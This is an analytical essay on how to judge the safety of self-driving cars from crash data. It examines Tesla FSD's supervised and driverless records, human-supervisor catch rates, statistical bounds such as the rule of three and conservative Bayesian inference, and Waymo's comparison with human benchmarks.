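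Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the November report "marketing puffery" and argued that none of its headline ratios holds up. Tesla executives have also claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that this claim was based on comparing airbag crashes in FSD cars with American crashes of every kind, including minor bumps, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

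Tesla says the better comparison is with its own cars driven by hand, and this seems right. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, went 2,031,221 miles per major collision in the October report. That is three times the American average, so the car and its owner explain a good part of the ninefold difference. FSD with a supervisor went three times as far as those manually driven Teslas. With this benchmark, the break-even catch rate falls to 66%. If owners catch more than two in three hazards, the system alone would crash more often than people driving Teslas by hand.

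Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This includes crashes after last-moment takeovers, so it is clearly better than counting only crashes with the system still on. The Office of Senator Markey objects that the federal crash-reporting order covers a longer period before a crash. Tesla's rule omits crashes in which the system put the car in danger and the driver then struggled for more than five seconds. There are probably few of these, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

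### An improvement that the crash rate hides

A supervised crash rate can stay the same even if the system gets much better, and it can fall without any change in the system. The figures here are invented.

| Version | Hazards per million miles | Catch rate | Supervised crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 99% | 0.10 |
| Better software, less attentive supervisors | 1 | 90% | 0.10 |
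| Original software, stricter monitoring of supervisors | 10 | 99.5% | 0.05 |

The software becomes ten times safer from the first row to the second, but the crash rate stays the same. A company that tracked only its crash rate would conclude that a year of engineering had achieved nothing. The crash rate halves from the first row to the third because a camera in the cabin now catches drivers looking at their phones. The company might wrongly credit its software for this improvement.

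In its submission to European regulators, Tesla makes an argument that could separate these cases. It notes that disengagement rates and non-highway collision rates both fell between 2024 and 2025, and infers that the system became safer as drivers came to rely on it more. The inference has some force, because every hazard must end in either a crash or a catch by the driver, so if both became rarer per mile, the hazard rate fell. But the argument requires critical disengagements to have become rarer, and Tesla refers to disengagements in general. Most of those are harmless, and their number can fall simply because owners have become more relaxed.

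### Attention to a system that rarely fails

The second row of the table assumes that supervisors become less attentive as the system improves, which is plausible because they meet hazards less often. A safety driver who covers 100 miles a day in a car with one hazard per 1,000 miles will meet one about every two weeks. If the rate falls to one per 100,000 miles, the driver will wait about four working years for a hazard and is unlikely to be as ready for it.

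Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts who drove loaned cars for a month while cameras recorded them. Some had a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. The researchers looked for signs that drivers had stopped paying attention to driving, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show these signs at the end of the month as at the beginning. Once they were used to the system, they were about twelve times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

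Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers each used very reliable automation for about half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the driver had to act. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The catch rate for this hazard was therefore at most 72% among drivers whom any camera-based measure would have rated as attentive.

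Neither study compared a better system with a worse one, so they only indirectly support the claim about improving automation. The field trial shows that people relax as they get used to a system, and the test-track study shows that half an hour without errors can make some of them wait too long to intervene. Training doesn't remove the problem. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its trained safety driver was looking away.

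Tesla has evidence to the contrary. It analysed where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes by its European engineering cars. Before a move to the right, 92% of drivers made at least one relevant check with FSD driving, compared with 81% when driving by hand. For moves to the left, the figures were 92% and 91%. Tesla also found about a third as many signs of fatigue per mile on North American highways with FSD as without it. Warnings to inattentive drivers preceded only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes.

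These results are evidence against the idea that owners generally stop watching the road, but they are weaker evidence about the catch rate. The lane-change study used Tesla's own engineering drivers, though the company says it got consistent results from people who were not trained safety drivers. The study also counted a glance at the car's central screen as a relevant check. A lane change gives the driver a reason to look, whereas dangerous moments often come without warning. Most importantly, Tesla measured where people looked, and drivers can look at an object and still hit it, as the drivers on the test track did.

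### Zhao's case against disengagement rates

Disengagements are far more frequent than crashes, but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that following them instead does not avoid the catch rate, because the supervisor's behaviour affects disengagements at least as much as it affects crashes.

Zhao and colleagues accept that many disengagements are near misses, and that near misses are a good way to find flaws before anyone gets hurt. But they object to treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. Some disengagements are false alarms, and some dangers lead to no disengagement because neither the car nor the driver recognised them. If the shares of false alarms and missed dangers were constant, an analyst could measure them once and correct for them, but Zhao and colleagues expect both to change as the system evolves.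 A driver who trusts the car more will raise fewer false alarms and miss more dangers, and each change lowers the disengagement rate without making the car safer.

They add that even an always attentive supervisor's chance of success depends on which failures the system produces, and software updates change the mix. Suppose that 9 in 10 hazards are easy to catch, like drifting slowly out of a lane, and supervisors catch 99% of them. The rest are hard, like a sudden swerve, and supervisors catch half of those. The overall catch rate is about 94%. If engineers then fix all the easy hazards, the hazard rate falls tenfold, but the catch rate drops to 50% and the supervised crash rate falls by only 15%. Engineers may well fix the easy hazards first, because those are the ones supervisors catch and report.

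In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models of software reliability to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. The models helped predict how many disengagements to expect, but Zhao and colleagues advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. The decision to release concerns the latest update, which can make the car worse even when disengagements are falling overall. If that update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure came sooner than expected.

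Zhao and colleagues do not rule out a better use of the data. An analyst would have to remove the false alarms, add the dangers that everyone missed, and track how drivers' supervision changes as the software does. Replays can help remove some of the false alarms. Finding missed dangers is harder because someone would have to search ordinary miles for them, and tracking supervision requires measuring the catch rate repeatedly. Victor and colleagues staged failures on a closed track, and a similar test could perhaps be run after each major update. Drivers who know that they are in a test may be unusually alert, so it would probably still overestimate the catch rate.

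### Which miles the owners hand over

The catch-rate relation corrects for hazards that arose while the system was driving, but not for those that never arose because the owner was driving.

Tesla's manual warns that rain, snow, fog, low light and direct sun can significantly degrade the system. A sensible owner will therefore drive by hand in a snowstorm, and will take over before confusing roadworks rather than in the middle of them. Suppose the system has 1 hazard per million miles in ordinary conditions and 50 per million in the hardest 2% of miles, and that owners always drive those hardest miles themselves. The system's recorded hazard rate will be 1 per million miles. A car without a supervisor would have to either refuse the hard miles or drive them, and if it drove them its rate would be about 2 per million. The hard miles that owners drive also count towards the record for manual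 driving, which makes the human benchmark look worse.

The type of road is easier to correct for. In the first ten months of 2025, highways accounted for 63% of the FSD miles in Tesla's submission but 46% of the miles that owners of comparable cars drove by hand. Highways have the fewest major collisions per mile, so this difference makes FSD look safer in the overall comparison. Across all roads, the submission's data give one major collision per 5.0 million miles with FSD and one per 2.0 million by hand, a ratio of 2.5. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, with its crash rate on each type unchanged, it would have had one major collision per 3.8 million miles, and the ratio would be 1.9.

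A driverless taxi that stays off highways would drive on a different mix of roads. On non-highway roads, FSD with a supervisor went about 2.9 million miles per major collision. If the supervisor prevented 90% of the major collisions that would otherwise have happened, FSD without one would have a major collision about every 290,000 miles.

Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates that non-highway roads rose from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. This shift alone should have shortened the average distance between major collisions, so it counts in Tesla's favour that the distance grew. The newsletter draws the opposite conclusion, based on federal crash reports in which airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026.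 By its account, these crashes rose faster than the miles driven. The two sets of reports probably count somewhat different crashes, and nothing published so far reconciles them.

### The submission to European regulators

Tesla prepared its *Article 39* dossier to obtain exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla FSD, incidenti 4,1 volte inferiori* reports that the company shared the data with all EU member states in April 2026, soon after the Dutch vehicle authority approved the system, and later published them. The dossier compares collision rates by road type, which makes it more informative than the headline figures. All of its FSD miles were driven in North America. A ratio of 0.50 in the table means cars using FSD with a supervisor had half as many collisions per mile as the comparison group.

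| Road type | Major collisions, compared with manual Teslas with active safety features | Minor collisions, same comparison | Major collisions, compared with manual Teslas without those features | Major collisions, compared with manual Teslas with those features in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Arterial road | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Urban collector | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
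| Local street | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

FSD compares best with cars without active safety features, but those are mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, so the gap reflects the cars' age and equipment as well as who was driving. The last column matters most to a European regulator. European Tesla owners have fewer major collisions than American ones, and on highways and local streets the American FSD record is no better than theirs.

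Subtracting a ratio from 1 gives the catch rate at which the system alone would only match the comparison group. For the comparison with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, this rate is 45% on highways, 69% on arterial roads, 50% on urban collectors and 40% on local streets. If owners prevent more than 40% of FSD's potential major collisions on local streets, which would not be surprising, FSD by itself would do worse there than a person driving the same kind of car.

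Tesla's results do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the scene, and Tesla concedes that differences within each road type may also remain. It asks readers to treat the results as associations, not as causal estimates from a randomised experiment. These caveats are proper, but Tesla's publicity has been less careful. According to Carscoops, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. Those figures are for a scenario in which Teslas using FSD replace every vehicle in the United States.

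Some of the dossier's own tests show how much a supervisor can hide. Tesla had trained drivers take FSD repeatedly around fixed routes in six European cities, so owners did not choose when to engage it. The company scored each encounter with a junction, crossing, sign or other feature as a separate test, and counted it as failed if the safety driver had to disengage the system to keep the car safe or legal. Of about 233,000 tests, 2,267 failed, including 846 at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs. The routes and the number of runs imply roughly 14,000 miles of driving, or one failed test every 6 miles. Interventions may have been rarer, because one intervention could count as a failure at both a junction and its traffic light.

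Tesla reports that none of these events was safety-critical, and many may have been harmless, such as taking the wrong lane at a motorway exit. But some of the 846 may have been critical disengagements, like those in which the Autoware van misread red lights. The absence of collisions on these routes is very weak evidence of what would have happened with no one in the driver's seat.

Emergency braking rates offer another hint. Tesla trains its European test drivers to intervene as little as possible. On local streets, their cars triggered automatic emergency braking 683 times per million miles, slightly more than the 654 for manually driven Teslas in Europe. Among North American owners on local streets, the rate was 56 when using FSD, compared with 344 when driving manually. One possible explanation is that owners take over before a situation becomes urgent, while the test drivers do not.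 Tesla instead points to the small European test sample, 37 activations in 54,000 miles, and to software changes during the period. The sample is too small to settle the question, and on every other type of road the test cars triggered emergency braking far less often than manually driven Teslas did.

### In defence of supervised data

Tesla would reply that much of this is beside the point because the driver is part of the safety design. It calls judging FSD only by how well it executes manoeuvres "a fundamental mischaracterization". This argument is good when a regulator is deciding whether to allow FSD (Supervised), because a supervised crash rate measures how often cars crash with the system on and an owner watching, and the regulator can use it without knowing the catch rate.

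The evidence for the combination of car and driver is also fairly strong. EVwire reports Tesla's figures for European customers from 10 April to 26 July 2026, which show no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles with FSD and 88 in 266.8 million driven manually. At the manual rate, the expected number of collisions in the FSD miles is between 8 and 9, and the Poisson probability of none is about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but owners' choice of when to engage FSD might.

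techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports that owners in Australia and New Zealand had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre with FSD than when driving by hand. The insurer Zurich Australia has begun offering lower premiums to owners who use it. An insurer loses money if it misjudges risk, so its decision deserves some weight. But the decision concerns drivers who supervise FSD. The discount would be sensible even if the system drove poorly and its supervisors were very good, or if cautious people were more likely to use it.

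The system's hazard rate must be at least as high as the supervised crash rate, leaving aside crashes that supervisors cause, because the catch rate can't be negative. A bad supervised record is therefore good evidence that a system isn't ready to drive alone on those roads, but a good record doesn't show whether it is ready.

### Austin with monitors on board

Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas, began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that this monitor was there to intervene if the system failed. Tesla has since operated cars without anyone on board, but its early record comes from supervised driving.

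*Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports 14 crashes from the launch to January 2026. The news site Electrek estimated the distance at about 800,000 miles, or one crash per 57,000 miles. According to Fortune (2026), Electrek extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles driven through November. If the cars also drove many miles without a paying passenger, the true distance was longer and the crash rate lower. The rate is also uncertain because so few crashes occurred, and the Poisson formula gives a 95% range of one per 34,000 to one per 105,000 miles.

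How this compares with human driving depends on which human crashes one counts.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Austin crash rate as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported crashes, as Jacobs gives them | 500,000 | About 9 |
| Minor collisions, Tesla's US average in November 2025 | 229,000 | 4 |
| Crashes adjusted for under-reporting, as Jacobs gives them | 200,000 | 3.5 |
| Upper estimate of all crashes, including unreported ones | 90,000 | 1.6 |

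The largest multiple is the least fair because Tesla has to report very slight contacts, which people seldom report to the police. Five of the 14 crashes happened in December and January. In two of these the car reversed into an object at 1 or 2 mph, in another it was stationary when it and a bus collided, and in a fourth it collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph. Only the fifth, with a fixed object at 17 mph, sounds like a crash that most drivers would remember. The figure of 500,000 miles also seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts only once, which makes human drivers look better. Tesla's definition of a minor collision requires a sudden change in speed of at least 8 km/h. Several of the Austin contacts would not have met that definition, so the multiple of 4 is probably too high as well.

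These cars still did worse than ordinary drivers on most of the benchmarks, even though they were driving in a limited area with an employee watching. By the reasoning above, the system alone would have done at least as badly, unless the monitors caused some of the crashes or the true mileage was much higher.

The crash count doesn't show how much worse the system would do alone. If the monitors prevented half of the crashes, the system alone would have crashed once per 29,000 miles, and if they prevented 90%, once per 5,700. Monitors plausibly prevent few slow contacts, since from the passenger seat they have a poor view of a pole behind the car and little reason to expect trouble at 1 mph. They could prevent a far higher share of crashes when the car approaches a red light fast. The 14 crashes are therefore largely of the kind that monitors are bad at preventing, and they are a poor guide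 to the severe crashes that monitors may have prevented. Tesla also redacted most of the narrative in its federal reports, so outsiders often can't tell whether the monitor acted or whether the car was at fault. A better estimate would require either a log of the monitors' interventions or enough miles with no monitor on board.

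## Bounding the rate of severe crashes from miles driven

When a car drives with nobody on board to intervene, dividing crashes by miles gives the system's own crash rate. But severe crashes are rare even among human drivers, so a new fleet may go a long time without one whether its system is good or bad. A record without severe crashes is stronger evidence of safety if human drivers would have had many such crashes over the same miles.

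### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven M miles without a certain kind of crash. If the true rate is r per mile, the expected number of crashes is rM, and the Poisson formula gives a probability of e^(−rM) that there are none. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rM) = 0.05, so rM = ln 20 ≈ 3

The fleet therefore needs about 3/r crash-free miles to rule out a rate of r per mile with 95% confidence, which is called the rule of three. The table applies this rule to Waymo's human benchmarks for its cities and to the US death rate in 2013.

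| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to exclude that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The last row gives the best-known result of a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use it as their point of comparison in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

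That figure also assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles to rule out a death rate as high as that of human drivers, and after two it would need 578 million. A system twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe would still have at least one death over that distance about one time in four. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

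### Rates too low to establish by testing

The same problem came up earlier with aircraft software. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates it requires. A typical requirement is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running in parallel.

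Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and an analyst knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only about one half. By that reasoning, a fleet that has just completed 3 million crash-free miles has roughly even odds of completing the next 3 million without a crash.

Matching human drivers is a much weaker requirement than the one for aircraft. The human rate of one death per 92 million miles is about one per 3.7 million hours at 25 mph, and a large fleet can accumulate enough hours to test that. But this usually takes thousands of cars already on the road, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release them. If the target is a system 100 times safer than people, the rule of three requires 27.5 billion miles, which is again infeasible through testing alone.

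### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before it drives a mile. Bayesian inference uses this knowledge, which the rule of three ignores. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the driving record. The result is the probability that the true rate is below some bound, which a 95% confidence bound does not give.

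The prior is difficult to choose because it must assign a probability to every possible rate. An analyst may have good grounds for saying "I am 80% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand" but no grounds for the exact shape of the curve on either side. That shape can determine the answer when the record contains no crashes, though it hardly matters when there are many. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference, a method that earlier researchers had applied to systems such as nuclear protection software. The analyst specifies only the part of the prior that they can defend, and the method uses the worst case for the rest.

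In the main example, the analyst wants to be 95% confident that a system causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013.

1. The analyst states a partial belief. Here it is 90% confidence that the system is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, meaning at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. The analyst also sets a floor that no car can beat, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. The belief leaves open how the other 10% is spread.
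2. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. The method picks the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. If there have been no deaths, that prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the engineering goal, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a system that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one.
3. The analyst compares how well each possibility predicts the record. A system at the goal would drive 69 million miles without a death 99% of the time. A system just above the human rate would do so 47% of the time.
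4. Multiplying each figure by its prior weight gives 0.893 for the safe system and 0.047 for the unsafe one. The safe system's share of the total is 95%, so 69 million miles are enough.

This is a quarter of RAND's 275 million. But the method can also require more miles than RAND does. With only 10% prior confidence in the same goal, the requirement is 476 million. For a record without deaths, the number of miles is

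n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence, p is the human death rate and ε is the goal.

| Prior confidence that the system is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who is undecided beforehand needs almost exactly as many miles as under the rule of three, while someone who is already 95% confident needs none, because they believed the claim from the start. Starting at 90% confidence saves 206 million miles, so the evidence that justified that confidence has to substitute for those miles. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the partial belief contains no information about rates below the goal.

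A single death changes the result drastically. In the worst prior, the 90% then sits at the floor instead of the goal. A death is almost impossible at the floor, so the one that occurred is strong evidence against the system being that safe. After one death, the formula requires about 1.6 billion miles with the floor that Zhao and colleagues use, one death per 10^15 miles, and about 0.9 billion with a floor of one per 10^12 miles. Nobody has good data on where the floor should be, so the method is much easier to apply when the record has no deaths.

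### Where 90% confidence could come from

The basis for starting confidence that Zhao and colleagues discuss most is a separate safety subsystem, such as a monitor that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software fails. Nobody can yet prove the main software correct because it relies on machine learning, but a monitor can be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The starting confidence would come from how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could then raise that confidence.

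This is a reasonable way to set a prior for a railway signal or a reactor trip system, which engineers have been building for decades, but self-driving cars have hardly any such history. A monitor also helps only if it detects the danger. In the left turn across the path of the hidden motorcycle, a monitor using the same sensors would have missed the motorcycle too, and stopping halfway across the lane may be the wrong response anyway.

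The record of the best driverless fleet also makes the 90% prior look high. Waymo's cars have been in roughly one-twentieth as many serious-injury crashes as its human benchmark predicts, which is a large reduction but well short of one-hundredth. Deaths might fall by more than serious injuries do, but there is no evidence of that yet. The developer, who usually knows most about the design, also has an interest in choosing a high prior. The figure of 69 million miles is best read as showing the value of very strong engineering evidence. Someone other than the developer should check that evidence before anyone relies on it.

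### Tesla's 3.1 million driverless miles

In October 2026 Tesla published its first safety report on taxis with no employee on board. Tesla Mag (2026) reports that the figures cover 3.1 million miles in six cities in Texas and Florida between 22 January and 18 October, and gives Tesla's estimates for human drivers over the same distance. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) explains that the figures exclude the San Francisco Bay Area because the cars there still need a safety driver.

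| Event | Tesla's count | Expected from human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate | 95% upper bound as a multiple of the human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with an injury | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% | 0.33 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 0.73 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% | 5.8 |

The upper bound is just under 1 event per million miles in every row, so the conclusions differ only because the human rates differ. Drivers with the human rate of injury crashes would almost never cover this distance without one, so if the count and the estimate are right, the system does better than people on that measure. The evidence that it does better on airbag crashes is weaker. The absence of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists shows almost nothing, because average human drivers would probably have had none either. Tesla's cars could be hitting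 pedestrians and cyclists at five times the human rate and still have this record.

The record is no more informative about the most severe crashes. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 0.17 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.5 such crashes over this distance. At the 2013 death rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 0.03.

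Tesla had made a similar claim on much less evidence. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, Tesla's head of AI software said in July that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla. Even leaving aside what "notable" means, Tesla's own estimates imply that human drivers would average about 0.5 airbag crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 61% chance of none.

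The fleet has grown so fast that most of the evidence is recent. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla announced its millionth driverless mile on 3 September, so about two-thirds of the 3.1 million miles came in the following six and a half weeks. Austin accounts for 68% of the total and Miami for 1.5%. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. With no airbag crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the rate in rain is about 27 per million miles, twenty times the human rate that Tesla assumes, so the overall result can't be carried over to driving in the rain.

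The result also depends on which human driving Tesla used for comparison. A Russian news item, *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), indicates that the estimates draw on local police records and crash investigations. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) relays Electrek's finding that the taxis mostly drive at low speed in limited areas and stay off highways. In the 43 crash reports Electrek examined, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. Low speeds make airbag crashes less likely whoever is driving. If the human rate on these routes were 27% below Tesla's estimate, the expected number of airbag crashes would fall to 3, and observing none would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

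A crash count also leaves out dangerous violations that hurt nobody. For example, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging speeding in school zones.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this includes miles with an employee on board. The announcement also didn't include crash counts for those miles, so it can't tighten the bounds above.

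### Injuries that Tesla leaves out

Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes an excluded case in which another vehicle hit an SUV and threw it onto a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. An occupant of the vehicle that caused the collision went to hospital. The rule is reasonable for judging the system's mistakes, since the robotaxi could hardly have done anything here. But Waymo includes crashes regardless of who caused them and records the worst injury to anyone involved, so the two companies' injury figures aren't comparable.

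The first-contact rule also affects the comparison with human drivers. If Tesla's estimate of 9.1 covers all injury crashes involving a human-driven car, it is too high for this comparison. In a typical two-car collision, only one car hits the other, so the rule would exclude perhaps half of those crashes. Human drivers would then be expected to have about 4.6 injury crashes that count, with about a 1% chance of having none. If we instead keep the 9.1 and include the crash that the rule excluded, Tesla has one injury crash, and human drivers would have one or none about 0.1% of the time. Either way, Tesla's record is better than chance would explain, though by less than the published figures suggest.

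The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* may describe a further case. It lists a federal report from September 2026 in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks in Dallas, and one of its two riders claimed to have sought medical care. The entry gives two different report numbers and no information on whether an employee was on board, so it is only a lead. If the trip was driverless, Tesla's figure of zero would need explaining, but even two injury crashes would be well below 9.1.

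Tesla counts crashes that happened while a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control, which makes its record look worse. Counting them is sensible for judging the service as a whole, but any miles that a remote operator drove are not evidence about the self-driving system.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has far more evidence, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five urban areas by the end of June 2026. It publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than its benchmark predicts, both as a number and as a percentage, which together are enough to calculate the crash counts.

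| Crash outcome | Expected at the human benchmark | Waymo | Waymo as a share of the benchmark (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 18% (15% to 21%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 18% (15% to 23%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 5% (1% to 15%) |

Luck can't explain a difference between 58 and 3. The size of the advantage is still quite uncertain, because a count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 7. The count of 3 may also rise, because Waymo classifies an injury as serious from the police report and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication.

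Most of the reduction comes from intersections, where Waymo had 12 airbag crashes between vehicles and human drivers would have had 241. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 34 against an expected 57. Waymo doesn't assign fault, but the other driver probably hit the Waymo in many of these. That would fit with airbags opening in the Waymo only 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 0.29 times in any vehicle involved.

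### Deaths in crashes with Waymo cars

At the 2013 death rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. At least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's driverless cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a junction, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another car. Another vehicle hit the Waymo in both crashes, but a count that ignores fault has to include them, just as the human death rate includes deaths that nobody could have prevented.

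The category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, so Waymo's published data can contain at most three fatal crashes. With two, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the 2013 human rate. Had there been none, the bound would have been 1.1, almost exactly the human rate, which RAND wanted to exclude. Waymo's fleet, the largest driverless fleet in the United States, has only just driven far enough that a record with no fatal crashes would put the upper bound at the human rate.

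Even this comparison is rough, because the national figure counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. Waymo has published a benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet compare its own record with it. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, which seems right.

Simulating past crashes offers indirect evidence about severe crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in their place. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, because a system that keeps to the speed limit and can't be drunk will avoid many of the crashes in the first role by default. But that result comes from the company's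 own simulation, and it is difficult to model what other people would have done.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

Not everyone accepts that Waymo has shown its cars to be safer than human drivers. Fortune quotes David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an "equivalent one driven by a human". Waymo's benchmark covers all local drivers, but for someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi, the equivalent trip is one driven by a sober professional in a fairly new car.

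Waymo replies that it can't compare its cars with taxi or ride-hailing drivers because nobody publishes those drivers' crashes and mileage. For the comparison with newer cars, it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. So the age of the car seems to explain little of the difference, although Waymo took part in the study.

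Time of day is harder to adjust for. People crash more often late at night, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where it drives but not for when. The public mileage data are annual averages, so they can't support such an adjustment. Whether the benchmark is too high or too low depends on how the share of Waymo's driving that happens at night compares with everyone else's.

Driverless cars are often empty, which could also lower their injury rate. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. It has 82% fewer airbag crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. If empty seats accounted for much of the advantage, the reduction in injury crashes should be clearly larger than the reduction in airbag crashes.

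The human benchmark for injury crashes also includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, based on a national estimate that may not fit Waymo's cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%, so the conclusion still holds. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't adjusted for unreported crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

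If sober, attentive drivers in modern cars crashed a third as often as the average driver, they would have had about 19 serious-injury crashes and 146 airbag crashes over Waymo's miles, compared with Waymo's 3 and 80. If they crashed a fifth as often, Waymo's advantage on airbag crashes would nearly disappear, but its advantage on serious-injury crashes would remain. Zipper is right that nobody has measured the equivalent trip. But a human driver would have to be very good to match Waymo's record on serious injuries, at least on city streets without snow.

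### Miles from different software versions

The 271.3 million miles combine every version of Waymo's software and hardware, which the company keeps changing. Waymo says this is normal practice in safety research, where studies of automatic emergency braking often pool data from several manufacturers, and that recent miles carry the most weight because the fleet is growing. An earlier edition of Waymo's data gives 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025, so 37% of the total came in the first half of 2026.

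Pooling data across software versions works well for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but it can mislead about the version now on the road. Suppose that earlier versions drove 250 million miles with 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million, and that a new release then drives 20 million miles at the human rate of 0.21. The combined record would show about 7 such crashes in 270 million miles, still 88% below the human rate, even though the new release is no better than an average driver.

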